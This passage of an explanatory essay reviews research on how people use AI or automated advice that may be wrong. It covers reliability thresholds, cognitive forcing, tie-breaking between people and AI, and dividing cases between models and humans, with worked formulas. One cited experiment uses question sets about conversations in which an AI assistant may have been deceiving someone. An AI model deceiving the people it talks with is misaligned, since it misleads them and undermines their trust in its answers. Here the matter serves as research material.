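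The model did even better at suggesting what to do next. Two doctors judged that it chose the correct test in 87.5% of cases, a helpful plan in another 11% and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. These scores are less certain than those for the diagnoses. The doctors agreed on 86% of the plans, but much of that agreement can arise by chance when nearly every plan gets the top score. Even so, a model that often gets the answer wrong may still give useful advice on how to find it.

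### Whether unreliable help is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimate that automated help that is less than about 70% reliable tends to make people perform worse than no help. This is the main evidence against following less accurate advice. Taken literally, it would rule out following the adviser in the invented example, which is right on 60% of hard tasks.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached the figure. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without imperfect automated help. Each comparison scored 1 if the help made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted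 to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no proper comparison with unaided people, and added three others. They also measured how large each effect was, where Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was significant. Their line was

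*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where *d* is the improvement in performance with the help, in standard deviations. At a reliability of 80% the line gives an improvement of about 1.05, and at 60% it gives a loss of about 0.37. It crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

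The crossing point also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies. They are the only ones that found the help made people do worse, so without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks.

In every comparison where performance fell, people were using the help for a secondary task while doing something more important, such as flying a simulated aircraft. In that situation, a false alarm diverts attention as well as reducing accuracy. The studies of people who had only one task found improvements, even with help that was right about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is therefore more relevant to people doing several tasks at once, such as pilots, than to someone asking a chatbot about a single decision.

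The type of error also mattered. One of the two studies tested two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The aid that gave many false alarms reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The aid that missed most problems reduced performance by one standard deviation on the first measure and slightly improved it on the second.

Reliability is also hard to interpret for an alarm, because staying silent when nothing is wrong counts as a correct response. If a danger is present 5% of the time, an alarm that never sounds is 95% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the crossing point when they counted correct silences, and below it when they didn't.

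A single threshold also doesn't account for how well people do alone. An adviser that is right 60% of the time falls below the 70% threshold, but following it would add 15 points to the accuracy of someone who is right 45% of the time alone. An adviser that is right 75% of the time meets the threshold, but following it could lower the accuracy of someone who is right 90% of the time alone.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on automated warnings, offers an explanation for why unreliable advice can be worse than none. People depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but when its reliability is below about 75%, they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. The paper also reports that when an aid is more reliable than the person, people with the aid do better than people without it, but worse than they would by always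 following it.

### Good and useless aids on easy and hard shapes

Few of these studies varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the help. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the biography experiment, varied both in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, using a very simple task. Thirty-six students in Taiwan decided, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The hard shapes lay near the boundary between the two.

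The students worked without help in one session, with an aid that was right 82% of the time in another, and with an aid that was right 50% of the time in a third. They were choosing between two answers, so the second aid was no better than chance. Each aid had its own avatar on the screen, and the program gave feedback after every shape, so the students could learn which aid was more reliable.

Advice had more influence on hard shapes, where people were about 8 percentage points more accurate when an aid was right than when it was wrong, compared with 4 points on easy shapes. But the 82% aid raised accuracy on hard shapes by only about 1 point over no help (confidence interval −0.4 to 3 points), so the true benefit could be zero. On easy shapes, accuracy was slightly lower with the aid.

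The researchers also measured efficiency, which takes into account the whole spread of response times. If *F*(*t*) is the share of responses that people have made by time *t*, the measure is

*C*(*t*) = ln *F*_unaided(*t*) / ln *F*_aided(*t*)

A value of 1 means the aid made no difference, and a value above 1 means people processed the shapes more efficiently with it. For example, if people have made half of their responses after 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60% with it, *C* is about 1.36. In the experiment, people who received correct advice were about as efficient as they were with no help, for both aids and both levels of difficulty. Correct advice could therefore help people choose the right answer on hard shapes without making them more efficient.

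The accuracy results depend on which students the researchers included. They left out four of the 36 students for getting fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that the students weren't engaged. But these may have been the students who followed the aid most. Someone who would get 75% of hard shapes right alone but follows every suggestion will score 82%, a gain of 7 points. The rule would still exclude them, because they get every shape wrong when the aid is wrong.

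Leaving out these students makes wrong advice look less harmful on hard shapes than it was. It may also hide some of the benefit of following a good aid. The 1-point gain was measured in people who mostly resisted wrong advice, so it is a poor guide to what happens when people accept it.

A second experiment partly supports this reading. Another 36 students did the same task with the two aids and the unaided trials mixed at random, and the analysis included all of them. The 82% aid now clearly improved accuracy on hard shapes and made no significant difference on easy ones. The mixing may have contributed to this change, so the change can't be attributed to the exclusions alone.

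The 50% aid slowed people in both experiments, but in the second it did not significantly reduce their accuracy. This counts against a fixed threshold of 70%. A useless adviser may do little harm beyond wasting time if people can see that it is useless. People could see this in the task because they got feedback after every answer, but most people with a hard medical or business question don't get feedback like that.

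### Whether people add anything to the adviser

In practice, most people follow some recommendations and overrule others, hoping to do better than they or the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

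So the first person in the invented example may not gain the full 15 points. If they use their own judgement to decide which advice to accept, they will probably end up between 45% and 60%.

A recent experiment shows why it is hard to improve on a stronger adviser. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to 420 non-specialists. The questions covered facts, reasoning, long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving someone. The table gives results for five of the question sets.

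| Questions | GPT-5-mini | One person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search | 86.7% | 58.5% | 28 points |
| Understanding long texts | 80.6% | 51.5% | 29 points |
| Advanced science | 68.2% | 38.3% | 30 points |
| Reasoning puzzles | 61.6% | 24.0% | 38 points |
| Expert-level academic questions | 19.3% | 9.5% | 10 points |

The model was much less accurate on the science questions than on the factual ones, but so were the people, and its lead hardly changed, as the objection describes. On the expert-level questions, both did badly and the model's lead was much smaller. Following the advice on those questions still beats deciding alone, but the advice would be wrong four times in five, so it is better to put off the decision or ask a specialist if possible.

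The lead is so large partly because the researchers looked for question sets on which AI does substantially better than people without expertise. They also took the model's most common answer from 20 attempts, which is likely to be more accurate than the single reply a chatbot user gets. On the other hand, the people weren't deciding entirely alone, since they could search the web and consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

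The researchers compared the model's answers with the majority answer of about three people for each question. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority 49.9%. On only 8.9% of questions was the majority right and the model wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right about 78% of the time, the most that any method of choosing between them could achieve.

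The best method in the experiment answered 69.3% of the 952 test questions correctly. It used the model's answer unless the model's confidence was low, and some versions also considered how confident the people were. The 0.4-point improvement amounts to about four questions, which is far too few to rule out chance.

These figures imply that the model was right and the people wrong on roughly 28% of questions, about three times as many as the other way round. Someone who overruled the model whenever they disagreed with it would lose about three right answers for every one they gained. They need a way to tell when the model is right, and its confidence was a poor guide. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

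People's answers were more useful on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people's majority answer 35.2%. Always choosing the right one when the two differed would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. But a single person was right only 28.4% of the time, so even on these questions someone working alone would have done better to accept the model's answer.

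Xu and colleagues then showed other people the model's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each. This raised a single person's accuracy to 38.3%, just above the model's own. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The help improved accuracy mainly by leading people to agree with the model, so they still did not correct many of its errors.

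The people in this experiment were not experts, and specialists would probably have caught more mistakes on the science and academic questions. Their *q* in the comparison rule would then be higher, and the questions they got right and the model got wrong might make up more than 8.9% of the total.

Some of the errors that people caught were on easy questions. In the set that required a web search, people correctly answered 12 questions that the model got wrong. All 12 were simple questions that a person could look up directly, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The questions that only the model got right required finding several facts in sequence, such as the year a politician was born and then the winner of that year's presidential election. Someone who checked only the complicated questions would have missed all 12 of these errors.

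## Ways to use advice that may be wrong

Someone who checks advice looks for recommendations that seem wrong and works those cases out again. Whether this helps depends on how well they pick the cases and how well they do on the second attempt. Let *r* be the adviser's reliability, *s* the share of wrong recommendations that the check flags, *u* the share of right ones that it flags needlessly, and *q* the person's accuracy on flagged cases. Final accuracy is

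*r*(1 − *u*) + [*ru* + (1 − *r*)*s*] × *q*

The first term covers correct advice that the person leaves alone, and the second covers flagged cases that the person then gets right. The table uses the invented hard tasks from earlier, on which the adviser is right 60% of the time and the person 45%.

| Check | Wrong advice flagged (*s*) | Right advice flagged (*u*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
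| None | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Fairly good | 50% | 10% | 65.7% |
| No better than chance | 30% | 30% | 55.5% |

If a check flags right and wrong advice equally often and the person redoes the flagged cases, accuracy changes by *s* × (*q* − *r*), where *s* is the share of cases flagged, *q* is the person's accuracy and *r* is the adviser's. The check therefore lowers accuracy whenever the person is less accurate than the adviser. The person can avoid this by sending flagged cases to someone more accurate than the adviser. If a specialist who gets 80% of such cases right redid the same random 30%, accuracy would rise from 60% to 66%.

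More generally, a check improves accuracy when

*s*/*u* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*]

For this person, the check must flag wrong advice at least 1.8 times as often as right advice. On the easy tasks, where the adviser was right 95% of the time and the person 90%, the required ratio is 2.1. It is about the same at both levels of difficulty, but is probably harder to reach on hard tasks because people miss more errors on them.

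The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate on all flagged cases. They will often do worse where the adviser was wrong, since some cases are hard for both. Suppose they get 55% right where the adviser is right and 30% where it is wrong, which still averages 45% over all tasks. Overall accuracy with the fairly good check is then 63.3% instead of 65.7%.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think before they accept an answer. Hospitals have used checklists and compulsory pauses this way to reduce wrong diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

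Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One forcing design made people decide first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
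| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that people did slightly worse on the rest, getting roughly 67% right instead of 72%, because they relied on the AI too little. This estimate is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

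Without help, people were right about 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. Those meals were not especially hard for people, so more thought could catch many of the AI's errors. On a task where unaided people would also be wrong, thinking for longer should catch fewer errors.

In the experiment, picking both the right ingredient and the best replacement was much harder, and only 17% of unaided answers got both right. On this harder task, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong suggestions. It did produce more correct answers when the AI was wrong (9% compared with 3%), but the gain was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thought. People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong.

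Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. More thought may not help much in predicting future outcomes. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts, in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people given no explanation, but more than people given a full one.

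Deciding before seeing the advice can also be a mistake when the adviser is stronger. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, those using conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Clinicians who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's scored 82%, those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the two ways of using AI could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Perhaps those who gave their own opinion first held on to weaker answers.

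Advice still influences people who have already made their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts assessing medical tissue samples moved, on average, about halfway from their initial assessment to the AI's. They moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, but being short of time is a poor reason to move further.

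### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

Another approach is to keep people from seeing the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method in which a person and an AI system answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie by answering independently.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions between two answers, made by 1,229 people. For every case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of unaided people and calculated how often the result would have been right. Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Because these results were calculated from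 past answers, they don't show how a tie-breaker would behave after learning that a colleague and the AI had disagreed.

To explain the result, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. Here the hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that people adopt after first disagreeing with it, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that they adopt. The two measures are

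discrimination *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people adopt right and wrong advice equally often, *d*′ is 0. A positive *c* means that they are reluctant to take advice of either kind.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong |
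|---|---|---|
| Person who received advice | 34% | 20% |
| Independent tie-breaker | 71% | 53% |

For people who received advice, these averages give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also too reluctant to take it. The same calculation gives a *d*′ of about 0.5 for the tie-breakers, who were hardly better at telling when the AI was right. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right when it disagreed with someone (it disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%).

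Always following the AI would have done about as well. It would have settled that 21% of cases correctly and the other 13% wrongly, and the tie-breakers also settled about 21% correctly, based on the averages in the table. So the method's advantage over advice isn't evidence that it does better than the AI alone. Any advantage over the AI probably varies from task to task.

How it varies matters on hard tasks. If errors are independent and both people are right with probability *q*, the method's accuracy is

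*qr* + *q*²(1 − *r*) + *q*(1 − *q*)*r*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI. The next table shows the formula's results for two of the data sets.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Tie-breaking, by the formula |
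|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review positive or negative? | 88% | 84% | 95% |
| Is a hotel review real or fake? | 51% | 87% | 69% |

On the book reviews, tie-breaking should beat both the person and the AI. On the hotel reviews, people were almost guessing, so asking a second person mostly adds another guess. People would have to be right about 72% of the time for tie-breaking to beat this AI. Berger and colleagues also compared tie-breaking with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or similar help. Tie-breaking did better than 11 of them and worse than three, and those three were all on the hotel reviews.

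Tie-breaking may lose its advantage over advice on tasks that are hard for the AI. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would shrink to 1.5 points with an AI that was right 60% of the time and disappear at about 53%.

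The method also fails when a person and the AI make the same error. If both mistake a rare disease for the common one it resembles, they agree, and nobody rechecks the diagnosis.

Tie-breakers take up other people's time. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed one, so 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgements instead of 100. An organisation can limit the demand on its best people by using them only for the disagreements. When the first person was among the least accurate third, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 17 points over AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, accuracy was slightly lower than with AI advice.

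### Letting the AI decide some cases

A system can also decide some cases automatically and pass the rest to people. It is no longer a decision support system for the automated cases, because no person makes the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to divide the cases and tests the result on true and false statements drawn from Wikipedia.

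Researchers first estimated *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that it is true. If the AI decides instead, its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. So the AI should decide when that chance exceeds *V*(*x*), and a person should decide otherwise.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly improved on its advice. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues think people relied too little on the AI mainly because they were overconfident; 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

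A second experiment tested the policies that followed from these estimates. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated statements counted as taking no human time.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
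| AI when confident, people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than giving people advice on every case, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received made almost no difference, which is unsurprising, since a probability near 50% gives them very little information.

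The division makes better use of people but doesn't make the hard cases much easier. People still got more than a third of the statements wrong when the AI was most uncertain.

The method also depends on knowing which cases are hard for the AI. The researchers used tens of thousands of statements with known answers to correct GPT-4o's probabilities until they matched its accuracy. Without such data, a system would have to rely on the model's stated confidence, which often falls too slowly as questions get harder. The system would then automate some of the cases that most need a person. Even the corrected probabilities could be too high for one kind of hard question and too low for another.

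In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The newer model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of statements between the model and people would still give people 13.9% of them, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

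The participants were also amateurs checking neutral facts. Agarwal and colleagues contrast them with radiologists in an earlier study, who judged the value of their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI's information. Telling people about their overconfidence might help the amateurs but not the radiologists.

### Support without a recommendation

Conventional decision-support software recommends an answer and gives reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that software instead show people the evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the choice to them. For a patient with stomach pain, it might list which symptoms fit an ulcer and which count against one, then do the same for gallstones. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as making decisions at scale.

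In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that calculated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or counted against a possible answer. People decided more accurately with it than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, and relied less on the system. However, underreliance rose slightly compared with recommendations.

In a newer test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found no such gain in accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI's outputs were right 70% of the time. Some people got a recommendation, while others could explore the evidence without one. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for a plain recommendation.

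Benk and Miller argue that people decided differently despite equal accuracy. They also used signal detection theory, but applied it to the task, so *c* measured how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. Recommendations lowered this threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

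A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. Without recommendations, the threshold was 1.16, far on the cautious side of zero, so people were missing many themes. Recommendations moved the threshold slightly towards zero. The shift would matter more in a task such as identifying a suspect, where wrongly saying yes does greater harm. The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

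Neither result shows whether the approach suits hard tasks. The approach should help people who can weigh the evidence but might overlook some of it. On the San Antonio flight, for example, a list of points for and against each route could have shown the turbulence on one beside the uncertain forecast on the other. But people who can't judge the evidence gain little from having more of it, and they lose an adviser that may be right more often than they are. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for experts who are making important decisions and have time to explore the options, which excludes many people with hard questions.

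Supplying sources is easier for the software, and links to sources have reduced reliance on wrong answers in some experiments. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that a link alone does not explain how the source supports the answer. The credibility of sources is also subjective and hard to build into a system. Readers therefore have to judge whether a source is credible and how it supports the answer, which takes time and is hardest on an unfamiliar subject.

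Software can also show a person where to look. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI support for pilots, describes growing interest in aids that are less centred on recommendations. Such a flight planner might highlight a narrow gap between two storms and leave the choice of route to the pilot. The pilot would then spend time on the part of the map that matters, without having to evaluate a suggested route.

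Such pointers can miss problems, as drug alerts do. In the prescribing experiment, students missed unsafe medicines more often when the alert system failed to flag them than when they had no alert system. A planner that treats the forecast as certain would not highlight the gap near San Antonio, because it would calculate that the gap stays open.
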